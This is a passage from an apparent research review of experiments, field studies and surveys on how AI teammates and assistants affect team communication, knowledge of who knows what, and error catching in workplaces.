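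| Program | Lowest | Same as novice | More pulling than pushing |
| Novice | Middle | Same as program | More pushing than pulling |
| Trained researcher | Highest | Best | More pushing than pulling |

Crews with the program as pilot scored as well overall on each mission as crews with a novice pilot, and crews with the trained researcher as pilot beat both. The program could request the information it needed to fly but rarely sent what the other two members would need next. The researchers think the pilot's way of communicating gradually spread to the rest of the crew. If so, the trained researcher's results suggest that a machine that communicated better could improve a whole crew.

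The counts of pushing and pulling include the pilot's messages, so the rate of pushing was low in crews with the program partly because the program itself rarely pushed information. The experiment with the pretend machine is better evidence that people themselves change their behavior.

### When the pilot makes a mistake

A later experiment in the same series tested error catching directly. Each of its 22 crews had two participants and a researcher in another room who imitated the earlier program. Over ten 40-minute missions, the researchers planted two kinds of failure. In a display failure, readings disappeared from someone's screen, and that person had to get them from a colleague. In a pilot failure, the supposed program made a mistake, such as flying on before the photographer had taken the picture or adjusting the altitude for the wrong target, and one of the two participants had to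 notice and correct it.

The researchers sorted the crews into three groups by performance and counted how many times per minute their members pushed information.

| Crews | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 8 | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Middle 7 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Weakest 7 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

All three groups volunteered more information when something went wrong, and the strongest crews did so most when the pilot was at fault. In one weak crew, the navigator sent nothing during a pilot failure, and the photographer later failed to notice a simulated cyberattack.

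Part of this link between pushing and success comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers ranked crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and crews could overcome a failure only by communicating. The experiment also had no crews with an openly human pilot, so it doesn't show whether people are worse at catching a machine's mistakes than a colleague's.

As the ten missions went on, crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures. The later failures may have been harder, or people may have learned with practice to work around missing readings without getting better at noticing that the pilot was wrong.

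Reviews of human-autonomy teams cover many experiments of this kind. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication and coordination tend to be worse in teams with a machine than in all-human teams, while findings are conflicting on trust, team cognition and performance. Much of this research used written scenarios or people who pretended to be machines, so the reviews are a reasonable guide to how people treat something they believe to be a machine, but a poor guide to what a current AI can contribute.

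### A ventilator in intensive care

In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive care physicians and nurses working with a machine they already used on the job. The participants worked in 45 teams of four at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a simulated heart attack, septic shock, or a collapsed lung after multiple injuries.

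The AI was Autovent, a ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing support by itself and displays its data on a screen. It is not a language model and could not join the conversation. People consulted it by opening tabs on the screen and looking for patterns. Every participant had worked with it for at least six months.

The researchers coded 9,850 events from video and tested which behavior tended to come directly after which. A z-value above 1.96 means that one behavior followed another more often than chance would explain, and a z-value below −1.96 means that it did so less often.

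| What came just before a new hypothesis | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asking a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In the better teams, people who consulted the ventilator often went straight on to suggest a new explanation for the patient's condition. They were also more likely to speak up, which Bienefeld and colleagues defined as voicing a doubt or contradicting a teammate. One team member, for example, rejected a diagnosis by pointing to the breathing curves on the ventilator. Bienefeld and colleagues had expected something like this, because objecting on the basis of a machine's data may feel less risky than objecting on one's own authority.

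The weaker teams consulted the ventilator about as often as the better teams, roughly 19 times in 20 minutes compared with 16. Perhaps they were less able to interpret what they saw. Or the difference may come from teamwork itself, since a team whose members readily suggest explanations and challenge each other will probably treat the patient better whatever machine is in the room. The study can't separate these possibilities because it was observational and did not change how teams used the ventilator.

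The evidence that consulting the ventilator helped *only* the better teams is also weak. The value for the other teams, 1.55, falls short of the study's own threshold, although the paper prints a p-value of .012 beside it. But by a rough calculation, chance could explain the gap between that value and the better teams' 3.01.

The analysis looked only at the very next event, which after a question to a colleague may often be another question. The negative values for colleagues therefore don't mean that talking to people stops them from thinking. Every team had the ventilator, so the study also can't show whether people would have talked more or less without it.

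A machine like this one contributes only when somebody consults it. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* makes the same point about AI in medicine generally, and recommends training clinicians to draw out the information an AI has, because otherwise "the data AI holds may never surface".

### A chatbot with all the facts, or only some

Conversational AI allowed researchers to give a machine its own facts in a hidden-profile task. Zercher and colleagues did this with 215 students in 81 teams, who acted as an airline's hiring committee and chose one of four pilots. Seven of the ten facts about the best candidate were favorable, compared with four of ten for each of the others. The researchers divided the facts so that most people initially preferred the wrong candidate.

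Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which had all the facts. The remaining teams had two people and Alex, which had only the facts that a third person would have received. Alex ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind those of late 2026. The people talked in person and typed into a laptop when they wanted something from Alex. Nobody told them how much of the information Alex had.

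| | No AI | AI with all facts | AI with some facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Facts held by one member that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Facts held by everyone that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |

In both conditions with AI, teams discussed more facts per person than teams without it, mostly after consulting the chatbot, Alex. The chatbot did not silence people, perhaps because it spoke only when someone typed a question, so they never had to compete with it for a turn.

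The fully informed chatbot helped a lot, but some teams never asked it for all its facts. Of the 22 teams that got the full list, 18 chose the best candidate. Only one of the other six teams did. Those six could have got the missing facts by asking, much as the maintainers might have an assistant that can read every bank contract but never ask it about Southbank.

When the chatbot, Alex, had only some of the facts, the teams discussed those facts a great deal but chose no better than teams without AI. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people trust a fact more when somebody else can confirm it. If only the chatbot had a fact, teams saw it as a possible error, questioned it, and went back to the candidate they had preferred before the discussion. In all eight teams that found the best candidate, at least one person had favored that candidate from the start.

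This condition comes closest to replacing one team member with an AI that has the same information, and the replacement seems to have made no difference to the result. However, a random choice among four candidates would be right 25 percent of the time, so teams without AI were already close to chance and could hardly have done worse. An easier task might have revealed a loss.

The timing of the information may also matter. In an online experiment on choosing a new product, teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared crucial facts in the first half of the discussion rather than the second. Hearing these facts early seems to have encouraged people to share more of their own.

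### An AI that talked the most

In July 2026, Nia Nixon and six colleagues published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, an experiment with 33 groups of undergraduates. Each group had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and "Clever Lamarr," an AI instructed to behave like a fellow student. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model that was far from the strongest available.

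SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI was the most talkative member of all 16 groups it joined, but its messages contained less new information and less substance per turn than the students' messages. Students in these groups also picked up less on what others had written (an average score of 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups), and others picked up less on what they wrote (0.068 compared with 0.099).

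The students with an AI contributed as much new information per message as those without one, but they wrote less and built less on each other's messages. That is a serious loss for error catching. Dov, for example, thought of Southbank only because of what Ruth had just told him.

Students with an AI also felt less like part of the group (4.58 compared with 5.27, a difference of borderline statistical significance) and felt that influence was less equally shared. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52 across the 16 groups). The researchers found no sign that any of these effects grew during the session, so the effects seem to have been present from the start.

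The groups with an AI had two people and the others had three, so some of the difference may come from group size. A student with only one human partner has fewer human messages to respond to. But each student might be expected to write more in a smaller group, and the students in the AI groups wrote less, which is some evidence against this explanation. Groups of two students without an AI would have shown whether the number of people mattered.

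In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, management consultant Graffius (2026) argues that the experiment tested one badly configured AI, not AI teammates in general. The settings limited each reply to 50 tokens, or fewer than about 40 words, which could by itself explain why the messages contained so little. Graffius also notes that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its talkativeness made students feel less valued. The experiment also had no strong measure of how well the groups decided.

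Two other studies help show how general the result is. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI took one of the roles in a shared control task. It communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates, while people in all-human teams communicated more than people in teams with the AI. The difference between the two kinds of team was visible when the task got harder and people most needed to communicate.

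*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's own posts were less alike when AI agents took part in a discussion, with an average similarity of about 0.30 compared with 0.40 without AI. People in discussions with a generic AI also felt more heard than people in all-human ones, by 5.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The posts may have varied more because the AI made the obvious points and people saw no need to repeat them. A wider range of comments would help a team notice more problems, provided that members respond to each other.

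### Five weeks with the same agent

A group's reaction to an AI might change once the novelty wears off. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked with an agent called Alex Ivy in weekly chat sessions of about ten minutes. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, again not a leading model by then. It decided when to speak, but the software limited it to about 30 percent of the turns so that it would not dominate the conversation.

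Nine teams had a version that challenged quick agreement, for example by asking "what if" questions. Eight had a supportive version that invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out when the team had ignored someone's comment. After each session, students rated whether they had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements.

Students found the supportive agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man." Yet teams with the supportive agent rated their own teamwork lower than the other teams did at the start and higher by the end. An evaluation after one session would therefore have favored the challenging agent, even though the supportive one might have come out ahead after five weeks.

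The agent may have slowly taught teams to include everyone. But the teams that found it least helpful improved the most, so Nixon and colleagues suggest that students may instead have bonded over disliking it. If the agent taught good habits, they might last after a company removed it, but it would be strange for a company to install an agent so that employees could bond over disliking it.

Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. In the climber experiment, though, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. A company that adjusts its agent to get better ratings could therefore end up with one that talks so much that employees feel less valued.

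The students' replies to the agent contained less agreement and less social language than their replies to each other, so they did not treat it as just another student. The study had no all-human teams, so it cannot show whether the loss of responsiveness in the climber experiment fades over several weeks. The agent also had no memory of individual students between sessions, so it could not have learned who was good at what over the five weeks, as the students might have.

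### An AI that runs the discussion

An AI can try to get people to share what they know instead of adding facts or opinions itself. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) tested this with 1,475 people in 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, some had a human facilitator, some got a single message encouraging them to share information, and some had no help. Facilitation led people to share substantially more, but it had no significant effect on their choices. Human facilitators did not significantly change the choices either, so the model's weakness alone cannot explain the result.

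*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with GPT-5. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty job. The AI did not have the facts about the candidates. After each member's message, it rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It wrote a message only if one of these scored above 70. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each person had their own facilitator, whose messages nobody else saw.

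| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Facts in that candidate's favor or against that one member held and shared, of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

People wrote about as many messages with an AI facilitator as without one. They revealed more of the facts that only they had when the facilitator was shared, and they spent less of the discussion repeating what everyone already knew when the facilitators were private.

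The private version is an exception to the worry that a private assistant keeps colleagues apart, because its messages were meant to send people back to the group with something to say. An assistant that told Dov to ask whoever wrote the refund rule would likewise send him to a colleague.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously. Even with the shared facilitator, groups left more than half of the relevant private facts unmentioned. Córdova and colleagues show that an AI can help a group reach the right answer together, but their results leave open how much better each member understood the choice.

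### From too little talk to too much

People got little new information from either the drone program, which offered too little, or Clever Lamarr, which talked too much. Counting the messages a machine sends without being asked would make Clever Lamarr look like an excellent teammate, because it sent so many. That count was a sensible measure when machines rarely spoke, but for a chatbot, researchers also need to measure whether a message tells people something they don't already know.

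Some of the earlier problems come from the limits of older machines. The drone program did not anticipate what others needed, and GPT-3.5 left it to the students to ask for the full list of facts. Current models can do better, according to *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models in small teams whose other members were language models and a scripted character. In one group of tasks, the character held the deciding fact without realizing it mattered, and the model had to keep asking until it came out. Gemini 4 Argon scored 94 out of 100 on these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92 and GPT-6 Astra scored 91. On tasks that required doing something nobody had asked for, the same models scored between 72 and 87.

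Cheaper models did much worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a successor to the kind of model used in the two student experiments, scored 38 on bringing out hidden facts and 21 on taking initiative, so those experiments might have turned out differently with a stronger model. Even the same three leading models scored only 43 to 56 when a teammate with a key fact became upset and withdrew. But these teams included no people, and the benchmark does not test whether a model leaves others enough room to talk.

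Other effects seem to depend less on the machine's ability. People planned less when they merely believed their pilot was a program, distrusted facts that only a chatbot had, and expressed less agreement when replying to an agent than to each other. A more capable model might earn more trust, but its teammates would still see it as a machine. Nobody seems to have repeated the drone experiment with a current model and a person presented as that model, which would show how much of the effect remains.

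Whether people talk less to each other depends on the AI's design. The climber experiment suggests that they do when the AI joins the discussion as another member. People did not talk less when GPT-3.5 only answered questions or when GPT-5 only facilitated the discussion. Suppose the ticket company's nightly agent finds double refunds at Southbank. If it works like the drone program, it may report them only when somebody asks. If it works like Clever Lamarr, the report may be one of 30 messages that morning, and people may stop reading them. An AI facilitator without access to the bank records could not find the refunds, but it might prompt Dov to speak if he had said nothing.

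*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that an AI could also tell people whom to ask. None of these experiments used an AI this way, although telling all-human groups about their members' expertise is one of the few things that reliably helped them.

### Which experiments counted caught errors

Few of these experiments tested whether a team noticed a machine's mistake.

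| Experiment | Machine | Main results measured | Did the machine make mistakes for people to catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crews with planted failures | Researcher imitating a program | Failures overcome, messages | Yes |
| Bienefeld and colleagues | Autovent ventilator | Quality of treatment, doubts voiced | No |
| Zercher and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Correct choices, facts discussed | Yes, when it had only some facts |
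| *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Messages, feelings about the group | No |
| Nixon and colleagues, five weeks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language, ratings of teamwork | No |
| Alsobay | GPT-4o | Correct choices, facts shared | No |
| Córdova and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct choices, facts shared | No |

Choosing correctly in a hidden-profile task involves catching the group's own error. The intensive care study counted voiced doubts whether or not they were justified, so a team that objected to a correct diagnosis would have scored as well as one that objected to a wrong diagnosis.

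The partly informed chatbot in the airline experiment always recommended a wrong candidate, so the experiment also happened to test whether groups reject bad advice. Of the 22 teams with recorded discussions, 13 rejected the recommendation and nine followed it. When the chatbot had all the facts and recommended the best candidate, 79 percent of teams followed it. The groups could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, though the better-informed chatbot could also give better reasons.

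But only eight teams in that condition found the best candidate, so at least five of the 13 that rejected the bad advice chose a different wrong one. They mostly chose a candidate that a team member had preferred before the discussion. Like the people who got AI advice on their own, they avoided the AI's mistake largely by keeping to their first opinion, which leads to the best choice only if that opinion is right.

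## What happens in workplaces: field experiments, surveys and interviews

Most of the groups in these experiments were made up of strangers who met once. Colleagues who have shared an office for years already know much about who knows what, and deadlines make a quick answer from an AI attractive to them. Researchers have studied such colleagues through field experiments, which randomly give some employees an AI assistant, and through surveys and interviews with people who already use one.

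### New products at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in the journal *Organization Science*, describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing a proposal for a real problem in their own part of the business. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, and most partners hardly knew each other. The AI was a chatbot built on GPT-4, and everyone who got it had an hour of training.

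Experts who did not know how a proposal had come about rated its quality from 1 to 10.

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Gain in quality over working alone without AI, in standard deviations | – | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Proposals rated in the top tenth | 6% | 10% | 8% | 15% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by only 0.15 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Pairs with AI wrote the most proposals in the top tenth, but their lead over individuals with AI was also only borderline significant.

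AI also made the two professions' proposals more alike. Among people who worked alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs without AI often handed in a strongly technical or strongly commercial proposal, perhaps because the more influential partner prevailed. Pairs with AI handed in more balanced ones.

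The advantage of AI over a human partner was largest for employees who seldom worked on new products. In this group, pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals without AI, while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher.

### What broader competence does to a team

These results could be good or bad for a team's knowledge of who knows what. Someone who has explored the technical side of an idea with an AI can follow an engineer's objections and ask better questions. At the ticket company, if an assistant taught Dov how the refund code works, he might see sooner that Ruth's rule should also cover Southbank.

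AI might lead marketers and engineers to stop talking to each other. Two Procter & Gamble employees who each work alone with AI produce two proposals, each nearly as good on average as the one they would have written together. A manager who counts proposals therefore has a reason to stop pairing them. Senior executives had told the researchers that the two sides struggled even to find time to meet. If AI makes those meetings unnecessary, a marketer no longer finds out that an engineer tried the same idea six years ago, or why it failed.

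The AI probably replaced general professional knowledge, such as an engineer's usual concerns. It had no access to what a particular engineer remembered unless somebody typed it in. The refund rule depends entirely on such memories, but early product ideas depend little on them. The experiment did not measure what participants learned about each other, and one day with a near-stranger would be too short to show it.

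It did test something close to error catching. Everyone first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop, so a random choice would have picked the best idea 20 percent of the time. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, the difference between these groups is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The gap between each set's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI, so people with AI do not seem to have faced a harder choice.

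The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people understand an idea less well if they did not work it out themselves. Ideas developed with AI were so much better that the chosen ones were still better on average. A team that judges only the final product would therefore not notice that it had become worse at choosing.

However, people with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect a place in the top tenth, so they were not overconfident. In the photo-sorting experiment, by contrast, AI advice made people more confident even when they were wrong. Perhaps employees who know their field can tell that they did not write all of a proposal themselves. In many proposals, the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences.

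Procter & Gamble gave money to the researchers' institute at Harvard, but the researchers registered their main questions before collecting data, which limits their ability to pick favorable results.

### Making ads with a person or an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recorded every message and edit, which is more detail than the Procter & Gamble researchers attempted. Their participants were 2,234 people hired online, rather than colleagues, to spend 40 minutes making ads for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another participant or an AI agent running on GPT-4o, and nobody learned which until afterward. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an ad.

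People working with the agent each submitted 50 percent more ads than people working with another person, so two people working together still made about a third more ads than one person with an agent. Raters judged the text better when people worked with the agent and the pictures better when they worked with another person. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

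People sent 62 percent more messages to the agent than to a human partner. Ju and Aral also report 25 percent more messages about the task and 18 percent fewer social or emotional ones. These last two figures probably refer to shares of all messages, since as counts they would be hard to reconcile with the first. If so, people sent the agent about a third more social or emotional messages than they sent a human partner, but those messages made up a smaller share of the conversation.

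People who worked with an AI agent edited the text themselves 62 percent less often and left more of the writing to the agent. Their ads were more alike, especially those of people who delegated the most. This resembles the problem of correlated errors, because a company that wants to test many different ads gains little from near copies, even well-written ones.

Social messages were associated with lower-rated ads, but the participants never worked together again, so nothing they learned about their partner could help them in future work. In a lasting team, a chat about someone's last job may reveal expertise that becomes useful two years later, so this result may not be a good reason for managers to discourage small talk.

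The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added or whether either kind of partner caught mistakes that someone alone would have missed.

### Colleagues who got an assistant for months

Two longer field experiments are more informative about relationships at work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers in several industries for six months. A random half got an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. People who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31 percent. The average drop among everyone offered the tool, including those who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours.

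Dillon and colleagues found that the tool mainly changed habits people could change on their own, while habits that require coordination with others stayed mostly the same in its first year. That is some evidence against a rapid decline in teamwork, but time spent on email is an ambiguous measure. Dov may spend less time on email because the tool drafts his replies to banks, or because he has stopped writing to Ruth.

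The second experiment measured ties between colleagues directly and found that AI increased them. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, an INSEAD working paper, covers 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees got an assistant containing the firm's own knowledge, and the others worked as before. According to Innovative Human Capital, a website on management research, the paper is by Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam.

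*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports that after three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks. They had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often than employees without it. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge, while generalists had a larger increase in completed projects.

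The researchers propose two reasons. An assistant saves people time, which they can spend with colleagues, and it helps them give more useful answers when colleagues ask them questions. Ruth, for example, might answer a question about refunds more fully if an assistant had found the old contracts for her.

A less encouraging possibility is that employees without the assistant took their questions to colleagues who had it. Those colleagues would lose this advantage once everyone had the tool. But if access were the only reason, generalists with the assistant should have gained as many new questions as specialists. Specialists gained more, which suggests that colleagues also wanted their expertise.

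This result is the best evidence against the idea that assistants inevitably isolate people. In the simulation by Figge, Anderson and Lewis, a team's shared knowledge was already shrinking after five weeks, so three months should have been long enough for colleagues to start having less contact with each other. More contact does not guarantee more accurate beliefs about who knows what, and one firm with a custom-built assistant is a weak basis for predicting what will happen at others. Still, both experiments randomized who got the tool, which makes them stronger evidence on this point than surveys.

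### Engineers who ask Claude first

The most detailed source of people's own descriptions of the change is Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff. In August 2025, the company, which makes the AI assistant Claude, surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said Claude was now the first place they took questions that they had once taken to colleagues.

One employee reported asking far more questions than before and taking 80 to 90 percent of them to Claude. Because the total has grown, the number of questions colleagues get has fallen by less than 80 to 90 percent, and may not have fallen at all. For example, the employee might have asked colleagues 10 questions a week before and now take 85 percent of all questions to Claude. Colleagues would then get six a week if the new total is 40, and about as many as before if it is 70.

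The questions that still reach colleagues are also different. Another employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80 percent, "[but] the last 20% is crucial and I go and talk to them." If people are good at recognizing which questions belong to that 20 percent, the questions that stop reaching experts are mainly ones that didn't need an expert. Dov's request for a file name would have looked like a question that didn't need one.

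About half of the employees reported no change in how their team collaborated. Others said they worked more with Claude than with any colleague. Some liked not having to take up a colleague's time, and some missed being needed. A senior engineer found it sad that junior people came to them with fewer questions, "though they definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster." If that is right, the juniors may get better at checking code while the senior engineer learns less about what they can do and where they struggle.

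Many engineers said they had become broader and could do competent work on parts of a system they would once have avoided. They estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their accounts contradict the simulation's assumption that AI makes people narrower. They agree with the Procter & Gamble experiment, though both findings may reflect what people can produce with AI rather than what they know without it.

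In one story from the interviews, an engineer who normally worked on servers used Claude to build a complex user interface. The designers were surprised and asked, "wait, you did this?" The engineer told them Claude had done it. If he had said nothing, they might have started to bring him their interface problems. Teams build their directory of who knows what partly by seeing what each person produces, and AI makes finished work a less reliable sign of its author's knowledge.

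People can also do a wider range of work while knowing less about it. One employee used to read through every setting of a new tool and could answer teammates' questions about it from memory, but now has to ask the AI. Colleagues may still think of this employee as the expert. Others worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem.

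Working with Claude sometimes brought people together. One engineer said that building, scheduling meetings and revising used to take a couple of weeks, but could now happen in a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues in the room. Colleagues then have fewer separate occasions to talk, but they probably see much more of how the others think.

The study has serious limits, most of which Anthropic lists itself:

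- About half of the survey responses came from open invitations, and the interviews went to the first 53 people who replied, so people with strong opinions were probably overrepresented.
- Responses were not anonymous, and employees may have hesitated to criticize their employer's product.
- An AI company's engineers are early and unusually skilled users.
- The best models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

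The study also did not measure how many errors teams caught or whether employees knew who knew what. It is useful because it shows that several changes can happen in one company at the same time.

### "Ask Claude, not the author"

By June 2026, one group at Anthropic had made it normal practice to ask the AI first. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) summarizes a talk by Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Engineers with a question about a piece of code used to look for the person who wrote it. Now they are supposed to work out what they need to know, ask Claude, and consider whether they can automate the question.

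This is reasonable because Claude helps write every change the group makes, so the person named on a change may never have thought through its details. The recorded discussion of the change may then contain more of the reasons for it than that person remembers. It is also better to ask first what one needs to know, rather than who wrote something, since the author is not always the expert.

The refund rule is the opposite case, because Ruth wrote it by hand and never recorded the reason. The new practice would work there only if Claude sent the engineer to Ruth. The practice allows this, since Fung mentions the need to find an expert to answer a customer's question. An assistant could be good at that, but a team would have to check whether it names the right people.

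Fung still wants human experts to review legal risks and security-sensitive code. This assumes that the team knows which changes are sensitive and who the experts are. Her measures of success include how quickly new people become productive and how fast changes get through, though she warns against confusing throughput with success. New engineers now ship real code within their first week, but they may not have met the people who know why the older code was written the way it was.

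The article is advice from a company that sells the tool, and it does not compare errors before and after the change. It is therefore weak evidence about the downsides of working this way, though it is good evidence that a team can choose to do so.

### What people and assistants learn about each other

When people ask an AI first, they add it to their mental directory of who knows what. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers, who had learned what the AI was good at and used it accordingly. They trusted it to polish a text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply scientific facts or quotations.

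These workers kept consulting the AI and checked its answers, although transactive memory theory would predict that people stop consulting a source they consider unreliable. Meske and colleagues therefore suggest that an entry for an AI includes a "trust marker", a reminder to verify. How well this protects a team depends on whether people keep verifying as the AI improves. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* cites a survey by Lee and others in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 tasks they had done with AI. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves.

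Colleagues also teach each other about AI. Participants interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) exchanged discoveries in casual conversations and weekly meetings. One said that a few people testing a tool together find its weaknesses much faster than one person working alone. A new technology gives colleagues something to talk about, at least for a while, and they learn who is good with which tool. That is harder if people hide their use of AI, as the title suggests some do, because their colleagues will credit them with knowledge they don't have.

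The workers Meske and colleagues interviewed complained that the AI kept no information about them between chats. Some assistants can now do this, so the complaint may be out of date for many people. The interviews do not show how such memory changes the way people work.

This kind of memory would still not give a team a shared directory. Ruth's assistant might have a record that she knows the history of the refund rules, but that doesn't help Dov if his assistant has no access to her chats. Pooling the memories would solve that problem, but an employee who has asked an assistant 30 basic questions about a subject they are supposed to know would not want the team to find out.

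### How many people ask AI instead of a colleague

Surveys have produced very different figures, largely because they asked different questions. In a survey of more than 22,000 employees in 10 regions, 74 percent of regular AI users said they now asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees use AI instead of collaborating with peers or supervisors. But in a US survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026), only 6 percent of AI users said they went to AI first when they encountered a task, while 58 percent said they first tried to figure it out themselves.

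These results are compatible. The 74 percent includes people who have replaced only one question in ten, and the 6 percent excludes people who think first, then ask AI, and never ask a colleague. None of the figures measures how many questions have moved from colleagues to AI.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 percent of 1,106 employed adults had AI do at least one task they once gave to a coworker or contractor. When a person did such a task, they learned something about the work, and whoever assigned it learned something about them from the result.

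Sometimes experts send colleagues to AI themselves. In the survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, 23 percent of AI users, and 34 percent of daily users, had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. Half of those who gave reasons wanted colleagues to be more self-sufficient, and 44 percent wanted to save time and avoid interruptions. These colleagues knew whom to ask, so the directory was working. But if this happens often, people may stop going to the expert, who would then hear about fewer unusual cases.

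Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a survey of 1,068 Australian employees in which 42 percent still went to a manager or colleague first. Meadowlands Media's *Survey* reports on a Gensler survey of more than 16,400 office workers, which linked heavy AI use to more contact with colleagues. That could be because AI frees up time, as in the European experiment, or because people with sociable jobs use AI more. Gensler is an architecture firm that designs offices, so it has an interest in finding that people benefit from being together.

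MyIQ's survey of 22,000 employees comes closest to measuring the directory of who knows what. Forty-six percent said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems, and 59 percent said they asked for second opinions less often than before they used AI. The drop in second opinions matters for catching errors because a second opinion is a check. But MyIQ sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, and respondents had to rely on memory to compare the present with the past. Remote work or staff turnover could also have caused the changes they reported. MyIQ itself says the findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

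### Fewer questions or a worse directory

People can ask colleagues fewer questions without forgetting who knows what. If Dov has worked with Ruth for three years, he learns nothing new about her expertise from asking his fiftieth question about refunds, though a newcomer might learn a lot from asking a first one.

Suppose that each time a new maintainer asks a colleague a question, she has a 5 percent chance of finding out that Ruth knows the history of the refund rules. If she takes all her questions to colleagues, her chance of finding this out within 40 questions is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If she takes four out of five questions to an assistant, she asks colleagues only eight of the 40, and the chance falls to about 34 percent. She would then need 200 questions to reach 87 percent.

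With these invented numbers, the newcomer eventually catches up, but only if nothing else changes. If people often join, leave or switch duties, the directory stays behind. An assistant should therefore do the most harm in teams with many new members and hardly any in stable teams whose members have long worked together. Company-wide averages could hide this difference. In the survey FM magazine describes, 38 percent of respondents said that newer workers now had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships.

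Message logs record who asked whom but not what anyone learned, so counting messages cannot show how AI assistants change what teams know. The questionnaires that researchers have begun to adapt for AI do not show this either. The one in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* asks students how well they divide and coordinate work with the AI, so a team could score very high on it even if its members knew almost nothing about each other.

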